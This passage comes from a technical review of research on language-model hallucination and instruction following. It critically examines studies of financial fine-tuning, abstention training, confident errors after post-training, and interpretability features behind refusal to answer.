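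They conclude that developers had fitted their models too closely to the old constraints. However, the new constraints were also chosen to be challenging, so part of the gap reflects difficulty. Their training experiments better separate overfitting from difficulty. In one, they trained a model on the same kinds of constraints as the test but with different numbers, for example limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the same range as the test.

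The gap has since narrowed. Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark*, a live ranking, lists Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%. But the 58 constraints and the code that checks them have been public since 2025, and developers may have trained on them, so a high score no longer shows that a model can follow unfamiliar instructions.

The constraints become hard again when they are combined. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) took 54 of the 58 constraints and placed up to three of them at different points in a conversation. They kept only tasks that a strong model had solved at least once in eight attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks, and the average across models was 25.1%. With three constraints, most models' pass rates were only about a third of what they were with one. The length of the conversation made no detectable difference.

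These are failures to follow instructions, not hallucinations. A summary with too few questions breaks the rule, but every fact in it may be true.

Newer models also handle rewording better, though the size of the remaining problem depends on how researchers measure it. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made ten close variants of each IFEval prompt and gave credit only if a model passed all ten. GPT-5's score fell from 95.9% to about 78%, and the weakest model lost 61.8% of its score. Some variants changed the request itself, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450".

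The drop for GPT-5 is less alarming than it looks, because requiring a model to pass all ten prompts would produce a large drop even if wording had no effect and the model made only occasional random mistakes. A model that passed each prompt with a probability of 95.9%, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 did better than that, which means that its failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

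Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from crude scoring. They tested seven models with 12 wordings of each prompt. On one set of science questions, Gemma 2, an open Google model, scored between 25% and 90% depending on the wording when automatic scoring expected answers in a fixed form. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, the standard deviation across wordings fell from 28 points to half a point. Crude scoring may also have inflated the sensitivity reported in some older studies. However, *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) still reports losses of 6 to 10 points for two 7-billion-parameter models on reworded questions.

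Individual answers can also change while average accuracy stays steady. In a sample of answers that people checked for Hua and colleagues, 73% of the questions were answered correctly under all 12 wordings or incorrectly under all 12. For the other 27%, correctness depended on the wording. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four models that read pathology slides, found no measurable loss of accuracy from rewording, yet 8% to 23% of the answers changed. An analyst who asks about a company only once could therefore get a different answer because of the wording, even if average accuracy is steady.

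Few studies of unfamiliar requests count hallucinations directly. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) counts them in responses to programming requests that no correct code could satisfy, such as one that names a fictional software package. Across 17 models, differences between requests explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while differences between models explained 15%. However, the study groups requests by what makes them impossible and does not compare tasks the models were trained on with tasks they were not.

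*Instructive Decoding* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of a model producing a plausible falsehood on an unfamiliar task. The model was asked to reword a question, a task it had not been trained on. Instead of rewording it, the model gave a wrong figure for the population of the United States. This is one case, but it counts against the suggestion that unfamiliar instructions lead mainly to nonsense.

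Hu and colleagues' theory that common associations can outweigh the details of a prompt may explain why a model answers a question it was asked to reword, since answering questions is far more common than rewording them. This mechanism would cause no error when no common task resembles the request. If the theory is right, the risky tasks in finance are those that look like routine ones but differ in some detail. Nobody has tested this by varying what a model is tuned on.

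### Six financial models and an unseen task

Wang and colleagues worked with six open models of 6 to 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Falcon, MPT, BLOOM, ChatGLM2 and Qwen. All were base models except ChatGLM2, whose developers had not released the base version, so the study used one already tuned for chat. The tuning cost about $300 for all the experiments in the study.

The zero-shot experiment tuned the models on three tasks and tested them on a fourth. The training tasks were answering set questions about commodity headlines, finding named entities such as people and companies, and extracting relations between entities, such as one company owning another. The unseen task was sentiment analysis, which here means deciding whether a piece of financial text is good or bad news. The experiment used two existing test sets for this task, FPB and FiQA.

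Their first attempt failed. They report that the models hallucinated and did not keep to the given options, which they attribute to "insufficient instruction diversity". They include no scores from this attempt and no examples of the hallucinations.

Their remedy was to recast the training tasks so that they resembled the test. In the original entity task, the model reads a sentence such as "Maria Keller joined the valve maker in May" and writes out the entities it finds. In the recast task, the prompt names one entity and asks for its type:

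- Instruction: What type of entity is "Maria Keller" in this sentence?
- Options: person, organisation, location
- Answer: person

They did the same for relations. They also had ChatGPT write ten instructions for each task and shuffled the order of the options during training. They removed all neutral texts from the sentiment test because the models had trouble distinguishing them from the others.

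They report results as F1 scores, which combine two proportions. For the label "positive", precision $P$ is the share of texts labelled positive by the model that really are positive, and recall $R$ is the share of positive texts that the model finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The table compares the zero-shot scores with those of the same models after direct tuning on sentiment. The test for the directly tuned models was harder in one respect, because it still included neutral texts.

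| Model | FPB, unseen task | FiQA, unseen task | FPB, tuned on sentiment | FiQA, tuned on sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM2 | 0.803 | 0.631 | 0.850 | 0.864 |
| Falcon | 0.791 | 0.625 | 0.846 | 0.840 |
| Llama 2 | 0.621 | 0.565 | 0.863 | 0.871 |
| MPT | 0.599 | 0.591 | 0.872 | 0.863 |
| BLOOM | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.810 | 0.771 |
| Qwen | 0.576 | 0.517 | 0.854 | 0.867 |

Every model did worse on the unseen task, even with the neutral texts removed. On FiQA, Qwen's score fell the most, from 0.867 to 0.517. Wang and colleagues suggest that ChatGLM2 did best because of its earlier chat tuning. That tuning may have included sentiment questions, in which case the task was not new to ChatGLM2.

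### How a valid label can be a guess

BLOOM and Qwen have identical scores, to three decimal places, on both test sets. Wang and colleagues note that both models often wrongly answered "positive", and the arithmetic suggests they may have answered "positive" every time.

If 70% of the texts in a test are positive and a program always answers "positive", its precision is 0.7 and its recall is 1, so its F1 for positive texts is 1.4/1.7, or 0.824. Its F1 for negative texts is 0. Weighting each label's F1 by its share of the texts gives an average of 0.7 × 0.824, or 0.576. A test with 65.4% positive texts would give 0.517. Always giving the same answer would explain why the scores of two unrelated models match exactly, but this is an inference, because Wang and colleagues do not state the proportions or how they averaged the scores.

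A model that behaves this way always answers with one of the listed options and is right about 70% of the time on FPB, but its answers are not based on the text. If it reads that the valve maker has lost its largest customer and replies "positive", the reply is a hallucination because it is plausible but unsupported by the input. The same reply is correct by luck when the valve maker wins a contract.

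Kim, Kim and colleagues took models tuned on hundreds of tasks and tested them on 58 unseen classification tasks. They measured separately whether each answer was a permitted label and whether it was correct. The models mostly kept to the permitted labels but often settled on a single one, such as "True". Researchers have traced such default guesses to the examples a model was tuned on by varying the tuning data.

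Listing the options therefore stops a model from inventing text but not from guessing, and it can make guesses harder to notice. Software that collects sentiment labels for a trading desk can automatically reject a rambling paragraph, but it will accept an unfounded "positive" along with well-founded ones.

Removing the neutral texts removes another safeguard, because a model that must choose between good and bad news has to pick one for every text. "Neutral" is the closest option to abstaining in this task, although it does not mean "I cannot tell". But giving models a way to avoid choosing might not be enough. When the pathology study replaced options with "none of the above", the models' accuracy fell sharply.

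### What *FinGPT* measured and what it asserted

Wang and colleagues measured how well six small models classified sentiment after training on three related tasks. The F1 scores show that some models carried over what they had learned to the new financial task and others barely did. F1 does not measure how often a model hallucinated, because it counts an unfounded guess, a misreading of a difficult sentence and an answer outside the list of allowed labels all as errors. To measure a hallucination rate, someone would have to read the answers and count the unsupported ones.

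The scores also do not show that recasting the tasks reduced hallucination. They cannot be compared with results from the failed attempt, which are missing, and Wang and colleagues changed both the tasks and the test data between attempts. They say they recast the tasks to narrow the gap between the training tasks and sentiment analysis. This is sensible, but it works by making the unseen task more familiar, so it offers little help to a bank that cannot predict what its staff will ask.

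Wang and colleagues' diagnosis, that the instructions had too little variety, is plausible given the experiments with hundreds of tasks or rules. Three tasks are very few by comparison, and wording each one in ten ways does not add new tasks. But they did not test the diagnosis by adding more kinds of task while keeping everything else the same.

The sentiment task was also not entirely unseen. The models did not train on the sentiment examples, but the researchers saved a copy of each model every 100 training steps and chose which copy to test by its loss on sentiment analysis. This probably made the scores higher than a user with a truly new task could expect. For a fair test, the researchers should have chosen the copies by their results on the training tasks.

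Unlike the scores, the statement about danger does not come from an experiment. It appears in a list of challenges for zero-shot work, where Wang and colleagues justify it by saying that precision is paramount in finance. They did not have anyone make a financial decision with the models' answers or estimate what a wrong label would cost. A mislabelled headline could be harmless if it is one of thousands averaged together, or expensive if a trader acts on it alone.

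## Experiments that change what a model is tuned on

Wang and colleagues attributed their financial models' hallucinations to too little variety in the instructions. The answers in the tuning data also matter. Researchers can test this by keeping the task fixed, changing only the answers or rewards for questions the model cannot answer, and checking whether it hallucinates more or less. Most of these experiments concern unfamiliar facts or missing evidence in tasks the model has practised.

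### What a model falls back on

Suppose the tuning data includes hundreds of questions about the dividends of obscure companies. The base model has nothing useful stored that links each company to its dividend, so the individual answers are hard to learn. It can still reduce its loss by learning what such answers usually look like, which is a small number of cents. Kang and colleagues propose that tuning teaches the model one "blind guess" for all its unfamiliar examples, and that the model falls back on this guess when a user asks about something else it doesn't know. They define the blind guess as

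$$P_{\text{unf}}(y) = \arg\min_{P(y)} \sum_{(x_i,\,s_i)\,\in\,D_{\text{unf}}} \mathcal{L}\big(P(y),\, s_i\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar tuning examples. Each has a question $x_i$ and a training signal $s_i$, which is the desired answer in instruction tuning and a reward function in reinforcement learning. $P(y)$ is a probability distribution over possible answers that does not depend on the question, and the blind guess is the $P(y)$ with the lowest total loss.

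In instruction tuning, the blind guess therefore matches how often each answer occurs among the unfamiliar examples. If half of them have the answer B and half have C, a model that gives B and C a probability of 1/2 each has an average loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Spreading the probability evenly over A, B, C and D would give a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Kang and colleagues ran this test with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the MMLU exam questions. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model gave the right answer a probability below about 70%, so the label includes some questions where the model already favoured the right answer. In one version of the tuning data, the answers to all questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both tuned models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions.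 As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached an even split over the four letters, and the second model's approached half B and half C.

They then used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, to test abstention. This time they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got it wrong in more than six of twelve attempts. They trained one model on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. For a second model, they replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know", and it increasingly abstained instead. A third model was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but their placement did not depend on which questions the base model got right. It abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar questions.

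The third model shows that developers who add abstentions to their tuning data have to match them to the gaps in the particular model's knowledge. Labels that suit Llama 2 would be partly wrong for a newer model that knows more.

### Rewards for guessing and for abstaining

Kang and colleagues also varied the reward in reinforcement learning. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one cost 3. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward for answering is

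$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

In one version, abstaining scored 0, so it was the better choice whenever the chance $p$ of answering correctly was below 0.6. In the other, abstaining scored −3, the same as a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is $5p - 3$, so in that version answering was better whenever there was any chance of being right. A random guess among four options scores −1.75 on average, which is worse than abstaining in the first version but better than abstaining in the second.

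As this arithmetic predicts, models trained with the first reward increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions, while those trained with the second increasingly guessed. Only the reward differed between them, a comparison that Kalai and colleagues' argument about grading lacked. The experiment shows that rewards can produce guessing, but not how much of the guessing in commercial assistants comes from their developers' rewards. Earlier tuning had also taught the models to abstain some of the time, so they did not have to learn this from scratch.

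Long answers are harder to score because someone has to check every fact, so developers often train a second model, a reward model, to predict the score. Kang and colleagues found that reward models also guess when a statement is unfamiliar. A reward model rated other unfamiliar statements as true when all the unfamiliar statements in its training data were true, and as false when they were all false.

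When a reward model overrates a false statement, it teaches the main model to produce more falsehoods. This should do more damage than underrating a true statement, which only teaches the main model to leave something out. Kang and colleagues therefore built "conservative" reward models that give low scores to unfamiliar statements. They had Llama 2 write the training texts and started the reward model from the same base model. Where Llama 2 lacked knowledge, its texts were mostly wrong, so the reward model learned to associate unfamiliar material with low scores. They trained a standard reward model on texts by GPT-3.5 instead, which could contain true statements that Llama 2 could not recognise.

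They tested the method on short biographies and on plots of books and films. After instruction tuning alone, 47% of the claims in the biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the standard reward model and 64% with the conservative one. For plots, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The number of true claims did not fall, so the improvement came from leaving out false ones. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a television puppet show, the instruction-tuned model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with conservative rewards called it a series of short films featuring puppets, which is much closer.

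FActScore, an automated fact-checker, both labelled the reward models' training texts and scored the final results, so some of the improvement may reflect what FActScore classifies as true.

### Teaching a model new facts

Tuning a model on correct answers can also cause trouble if the model does not already know them. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tuned Google's PaLM 2-S base model on short questions, such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. To find out what the model knew beforehand, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. They recorded its most probable answer and 16 randomly sampled answers each time, and used the results to define four categories of prior knowledge.

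| Category | What the base model did | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Its most probable answer was right all ten times | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Its most probable answer was right some of the time | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Its most probable answer was never right, but a random sample sometimes was | 17% |
| Unknown | No answer was ever right | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues kept the number of tuning examples fixed and varied the share that were Unknown. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the others. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it could reproduce most of the known answers but few of the Unknown ones. They continued to 50 passes, by which time the model had learned every example. Accuracy on new questions usually fell after the peak, and it fell furthest when many of the examples were Unknown. The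 model answered every question, so lower accuracy meant more wrong answers.

A simple linear formula describes the pattern:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and Unknown examples that the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the tuning set. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy. If half the tuning set is Unknown, the predicted accuracy is 39.8% when the model has learned 90% of the known examples and 10% of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned every example. The measured drop for such a set was slightly larger, from 43.0% at the peak to 38.8% after 50 passes.

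Stopping at the peak avoids most of the harm because the model has not yet learned many Unknown examples. Removing the Unknown examples made almost no difference at that point but helped a lot after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues caution that early stopping may work less well when a developer tunes on many tasks at once, since each task may have its own best stopping point.

The model became less accurate even on facts it had known well. After training only on Unknown examples, it answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Accuracy also fell, though by less, on seven kinds of question absent from the tuning data, so training on the locations of obscure places could make the model give wrong answers about who founded a company.

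Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge does not support. Another possibility is that the new facts overwrite old ones. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained very small language models on invented biographies, so they could control exactly which facts were in the training data. As soon as these models began to learn details about individual people, they also began to give wrong details, with too much confidence, about people who were not in that data.

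When Zucchet and colleagues then tuned the models on new people, recall of the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the tuning data helped the models recover later but did not prevent the initial collapse. A tiny network that only stored associations, with no language involved, behaved similarly, which supports the overwriting explanation.

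The two studies differ in when the models lost known facts. PaLM 2-S retained its best-known facts at the early stopping point, even when every tuning example was new to it. The small models lost theirs almost immediately, so early stopping would not have prevented the loss.

Replacing the answers in the Unknown examples with "I don't know" prevented the decline in PaLM 2-S, but both explanations predict this, because training on an abstention neither rewards guessing nor teaches a new fact. With half the examples relabelled, the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the early stopping point and was right on 61.8% of those, which makes it right on about 36% of all questions and wrong on 22%. The model trained on the original answers was right on 43% and wrong on 57%. Relabelling therefore led to about 35 fewer wrong answers and about seven fewer right ones per hundred questions.

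Filtering the data too strictly also lowers accuracy. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts reached 40.5% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for one trained on MaybeKnown facts. The second model had learned to give answers that it recalled less reliably.

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, on questions with short answers. Meta still applied the idea to Llama 3, choosing tuning examples that matched what the model had learned in pretraining. Both studies give banks a reason not to use tuning to teach a model figures from internal reports, which are new to the model.

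### Confidence after each stage of post-training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared models saved after each stage of post-training, using Llama-3.1-8B and the Tülu 3 models that other researchers had built from it with published training data. The first stage was instruction tuning. The second was direct preference optimisation, which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. The third was reinforcement learning in which a program checks the answers.

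Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. Huang and colleagues counted an answer as confident if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 95%. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident errors, share of all questions | Confident right answers, share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
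| Base model | 63 | 0.28% | 6.49% | 4.2% |
| After instruction tuning | 258 | 1.16% | 13.25% | 8.0% |
| After preference training | 621 | 2.79% | 21.29% | 11.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 852 | 3.83% | 24.62% | 13.5% |

Confident errors became more than 13 times as common, but confident right answers also became almost four times as common. For a firm that acts only on confident answers, the most important figure is the error rate among those answers (last column), which roughly tripled. That is still a serious problem, because a filter based on the model's own probabilities lets all these errors through.

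Huang and colleagues trace part of the increase to the formula for preference training. Let $\Delta$ be how far training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and let $\beta$ be a constant. The loss for a pair is $-\ln\sigma(\beta\Delta)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and its slope is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so widening the gap always lowers the loss, even when the model has no knowledge of the fact. The slope's magnitude shrinks quickly as the gap grows, from half of $\beta$ when $\Delta$ is zero to less than 1% of $\beta$ when $\beta\Delta$ reaches 5. The mathematics shows that nothing in the objective stops the gap from growing, but it does not show that this growth caused the errors.

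An experiment on Mistral-7B gives the idea some support. Huang and colleagues limited the gap, with a tighter limit when the model was uncertain. This helped mainly when training was long. After eight passes through the preference data, the model made 1,559 confident errors, compared with 2,409 under the ordinary formula. After one pass, it made 1,591, compared with 1,630.

The format of the question also affects how often models make confident errors. Huang and colleagues asked three instruction-tuned models the same questions with and without the usual chat markers. Mistral-7B made 1,630 confident errors with the markers and 864 without them, while its base model made 63. For Llama-3-8B, the counts were 637, 108 and 18, and for Qwen3-8B they were 924, 378 and 92. Without the markers, about half of the increase over the base model remained in Mistral, a third in Qwen and 15% in Llama. These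 counts do not support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that changes to the models' parameters explain most of the increase. The drop in errors without the markers fits Chan and colleagues' point that the assistant's marker itself prompts text that looks like a successful response.

The paper's accuracy figures are also inconsistent. In one table, Mistral-7B's overall accuracy falls from 52.3% to 41.6% after instruction tuning, but in another it rises on both sets of questions. The steady increase across the four stages is more convincing than any single count, because the answers were about equally long at every stage, so length should not have distorted the averages.

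### False statements in rewarded reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and reinforcement learning usually rewards only the final answer. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied what happens to false statements in that reasoning. In their illustration, a model writes that Mount Everest might be in Arizona, then rejects the idea and answers correctly. The reward makes the entire text more probable, including the sentence about Arizona.

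They trained six open models on trivia questions and on questions about a collection of stories. They extracted false statements from the reasoning behind correct answers and turned each one into a multiple-choice question with the falsehood as one of four options. They then compared how often the model picked the falsehood before and after the training step that rewarded it.

After training, the models picked rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average. The increase was only 0.17 points for falsehoods they had produced on questions outside the training set, which largely rules out the possibility that training simply made the models more certain of everything. Retracting a falsehood gave almost no protection, since in each model the effect for retracted falsehoods was within 0.18 points of the effect for those the model had let stand.

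The effect was strongest on hard questions, possibly because of how the training method weights correct answers. It compares several attempts at the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. In a group of eight, a correct attempt gets a weight of 2.65 if it is the only correct one, but 0.38 if seven are correct. A lucky success on a hard question therefore has about seven times the influence of a success on an easy one, and any falsehoods in its reasoning are reinforced with the same weight.

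Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the options with "None of the above". After training that rewarded a falsehood, models chose this option 7.23 points less often on average. A second pass through the data did not reverse the memorisation, and a common penalty for drifting too far from the original model reduced it only slightly.

These figures are not hallucination rates, because picking a falsehood from a list is easier than producing it unprompted. However, the probability that the models assigned to the false statements as free text also rose. Each effect is small, but between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a falsehood, according to GPT-4.1-mini, which checked them. In finance, a model might reason that the valve maker's operating cash flow was €64 million, then correct itself and answer €47 million. Rewarding the right answer would also reinforce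 the wrong figure.

### Finance-tuned models that write summaries

Li and Liu (2026), in *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails*, tested whether tuning on financial text makes a model's summaries more or less reliable. They started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which they call "Base" although its developers had already tuned it to follow instructions.

They made two main variants. They tuned the first, here called the style-tuned model, on about 1,000 synthetic examples of summaries, key points and risk factors in the style of professional financial writing. For the second, the mixed-data model, they added 2,000 calculations and 500 questions about financial concepts to these examples.

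All three models summarised the same 240 texts, of which 160 were synthetic and 80 were excerpts from 10-K filings, the annual reports that American listed companies file with the regulator. Half of the texts contained absolute figures, such as amounts of money, and the rest did not, though some gave percentages.

Li and Liu mainly measure overt fabrication, where a summary contains a currency amount, such as "USD 1.3 billion", that is not in the text. They found this in 5.4% of the starting model's summaries, 82.5% of the style-tuned model's and 90.8% of the mixed-data model's.

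Many of the invented amounts recurred across summaries. "USD 3.3 billion" appeared in 37% of the style-tuned model's summaries and "USD 1011 million" in half of the mixed-data model's. Neither appeared in any of the starting model's summaries. One excerpt, from Nvidia, reported a 142% rise in data centre revenue and gave no amounts. The starting model repeated the 142%, but the style-tuned model left it out and reported revenue of USD 1.3 billion, growth of 13%, operating cash flow of USD 1038 million and a decline in operating income.

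The phrase "operating cash flow of USD" appeared in 97% of the style-tuned model's summaries and 80% of the mixed-data model's. Some of the source texts may have reported operating cash flow, so the phrase alone does not prove fabrication. The same amounts recurring in summaries of unrelated texts are much stronger evidence of it.

This looks very much like Kang and colleagues' blind guess. A model that has learned that a financial summary contains revenue, growth and cash flow will supply all three whether or not the source text includes them. But Li and Liu did not trace the stock amounts to particular tuning examples, so the link is an inference.

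Style tuning improved the model's extraction of key points, raising its score on an automatic five-point scale from 3.8 to 4.9, but its score for summaries fell from 4.7 to 1.6. A firm that tested only extraction would have concluded that the tuning was a success.

### Did the calculations make it worse?

Li and Liu conclude that training on calculations increases fabrication. The mixed-data model was tuned on 3,500 examples and the style-tuned model on only 1,000, so the amount of training could also explain the difference. To check this, they tuned another model on 3,500 examples of financial writing alone. Its rate of overt fabrication was 64.6%, well below the mixed-data model's 90.8%.

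This control has a serious fault. In all 27 of its summaries of synthetic texts that Li and Liu inspected, the model repeated one sentence pattern until it ran out of space. That left little room to invent anything, so the 64.6% rate is probably too low. Li and Liu acknowledge the fault but maintain that it does not affect the 26-point gap between the control and the mixed-data model. But an artificially low rate for the control must make the gap look larger.

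The breakdown by type of text is another reason for doubt. It shows how many summaries Li and Liu's automatic detector flagged for overt fabrication.

| Type of text | Summaries per model | Starting model | Style-tuned model | Mixed-data model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, no absolute figures | 80 | 0 | 80 (100%) | 80 (100%) |
| Real filings, no absolute figures | 40 | 1 (2.5%) | 36 (90%) | 28 (70%) |
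| Synthetic, with absolute figures | 80 | 0 | 47 (58.8%) | 76 (95%) |
| Real filings, with absolute figures | 40 | 14 (35%) | 36 (90%) | 34 (85%) |

The mixed-data model did worse than the style-tuned model only on synthetic texts with figures. On real filings it did better, with or without figures. Across all texts without figures, the fabrication rates were 0.8% for the starting model, 96.7% for the style-tuned model and 90.0% for the mixed-data model. The claim that calculation training makes fabrication worse therefore depends only on the synthetic texts with figures. Li and Liu also added the calculations and the finance questions together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

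They also contrast the models' improvement at arithmetic with their declining restraint. The evidence for the improvement comes from another model, which they tuned only on calculations. It came within 1% of the right result on 32% of 50 problems, while the starting model did so on none. That is still not accurate enough for accounting.

### What the detector's mistakes change

The detector flagged 14 of the starting model's 40 summaries of real filings with figures. Li and Liu say that the amounts in these summaries were in the filings and that the detector had reacted to how the model wrote them. If so, the starting model fabricated an amount in at most one of its 240 summaries, and its true fabrication rate was close to zero.

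The tuned models' summaries of real filings might contain false alarms too. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 35% of their sound summaries of this type. A true rate $r$ then produces an observed rate of

$$r + 0.35\,(1-r)$$

An observed rate of 90% implies a true rate of about 85% for the style-tuned model, and an observed 85% implies about 77% for the mixed-data model. These texts are a sixth of the total, so the overall rates would fall by little more than one percentage point. Even if every flag on these 40 texts were false, the overall rates would be about 68% and 77%.

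A check by two human annotators supports the same conclusion. In the 142 cases where they agreed with each other, the detector raised seven false alarms, six of them on the starting model. Its mistakes therefore mostly make the gap between the starting model and the tuned models look smaller than it is.

The tuned models may still restate genuine amounts in their own format, so the detector's false-alarm rate on their summaries could differ from its rate on the starting model's. Texts without absolute figures avoid this problem, because any sum of money in the summary must come from somewhere other than the text. The 40 real excerpts of this kind are the best test in the study, because the synthetic texts may resemble the tuning data. On these excerpts, the detector flagged one summary by the starting model, 36 by the style-tuned model and 28 by the mixed-data model. A difference that large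 is very unlikely to be chance.

The paper contains several numerical slips, none of which changes the main contrast. The abstract gives 98% for the mixed-data model, but the results give 90.8%. The starting model's 15 flagged summaries are 6.25% of 240, not 5.4%. The style-tuned model's counts add up to 199, not the stated 198.

How far the result extends to other models is much less clear. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 dates from 2023 and is much smaller than the leading models of 2026. Li and Liu tuned it on synthetic examples, and the calculation data contained no signal about when to leave numbers out. A larger model, or one tuned on carefully checked summaries of real reports, might lose less of its ability to leave numbers out when it should. The study shows that a small financial tuning set can do severe damage, but it does not establish that financial tuning always does.

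It also complicates the claim in *FinGPT*. Both tuned models had just practised summarising, so the task was familiar, yet when the evidence was missing they fabricated far more than the starting model, which had no special training in financial summaries. The experiments with "I don't know" suggest a direct test that Li and Liu did not run, which is to add examples in which a text without figures has a summary that mentions no amounts, keep the rest of the tuning data the same, and count the invented sums again.

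## Studies of what happens inside the model when it should abstain

Training experiments show that desired answers and rewards affect whether a model guesses or abstains, but not how a trained model arrives at either when given a question. To study that, researchers record the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt, change some of them, and check whether the output changes. They usually call abstention "refusal".

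### Features and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, 2,048 of them in a small model such as Qwen3-1.7B. A single number in the list rarely has a clear meaning, because the model represents more concepts than the list has places. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the list $x$ as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

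$$x \approx b + \sum_j a_j d_j$$

Each pattern $d_j$ belongs to one feature, $a_j$ measures how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. The autoencoder learns to reproduce $x$ while keeping nearly every $a_j$ at zero, which is why it is called sparse. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic found features for San Francisco, the scientist Rosalind Franklin and lithium.

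A label is only a guess about what a feature does. Steering tests the guess by adding a multiple of the feature's pattern to the model's own numbers and letting the model continue:

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \alpha\, d_j$$

A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If strengthening an "unknown name" feature makes the model abstain, but adding a random pattern of the same size does not, the feature can influence abstention. The model may still not rely on the feature in ordinary use, especially if the effect needs a very large $\alpha$.

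### Known and unknown names

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for features that separate names a model knows facts about from names it doesn't. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the rest.

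The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of name. One responds to LeBron James and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine". Another responds to the made-up player Wilson Brown, to "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model and then steered the chat version, which Google had trained to abstain on some questions. On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the unknown feature in the 2-billion-parameter version raised abstention to nearly 100%, and removing the feature's pattern from the model's weights made abstention much rarer. Strengthening the known feature had only a slight effect overall, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, on whom it had previously abstained. This suggests that tuning taught the model to abstain in response to a signal the base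 model already had.

The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The push was also about twice the size of the model's own activity in those layers.

The unknown feature affects recall as well as abstention. Attention heads are components that move information between tokens, and some of them carry facts from a name to the place where the answer starts. Strengthening the unknown feature made these heads draw less on the name, even for names the model had learned facts about.

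### Declining by default

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the process in more detail in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2024. They built an approximate copy of the model out of 30 million features and mapped which features raised or lowered the activity of others on a given prompt. They checked the map by changing features in the original model.

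When Haiku was asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, in a prompt with chat markers, it replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. When it had to continue a plain sentence about Batkin without the markers, it supplied pickleball. The map suggested that the markers activate a group of "can't answer" features whatever the question is, and that an unfamiliar name activates these features further. When the question was about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppressed this group and Haiku answered "Basketball".

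Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes declining to answer as Claude's default. According to this account, post-training instils this default in a model that would otherwise guess, and recognising a name suppresses it. The markers seem to work differently in other models, since they increased confident errors in the three that Huang and colleagues tested.

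Steering mostly supported the account. Strengthening the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made Haiku name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified". But strengthening the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question did not make Haiku abstain, and the changes that worked were large compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

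### A familiar company and an unknown figure

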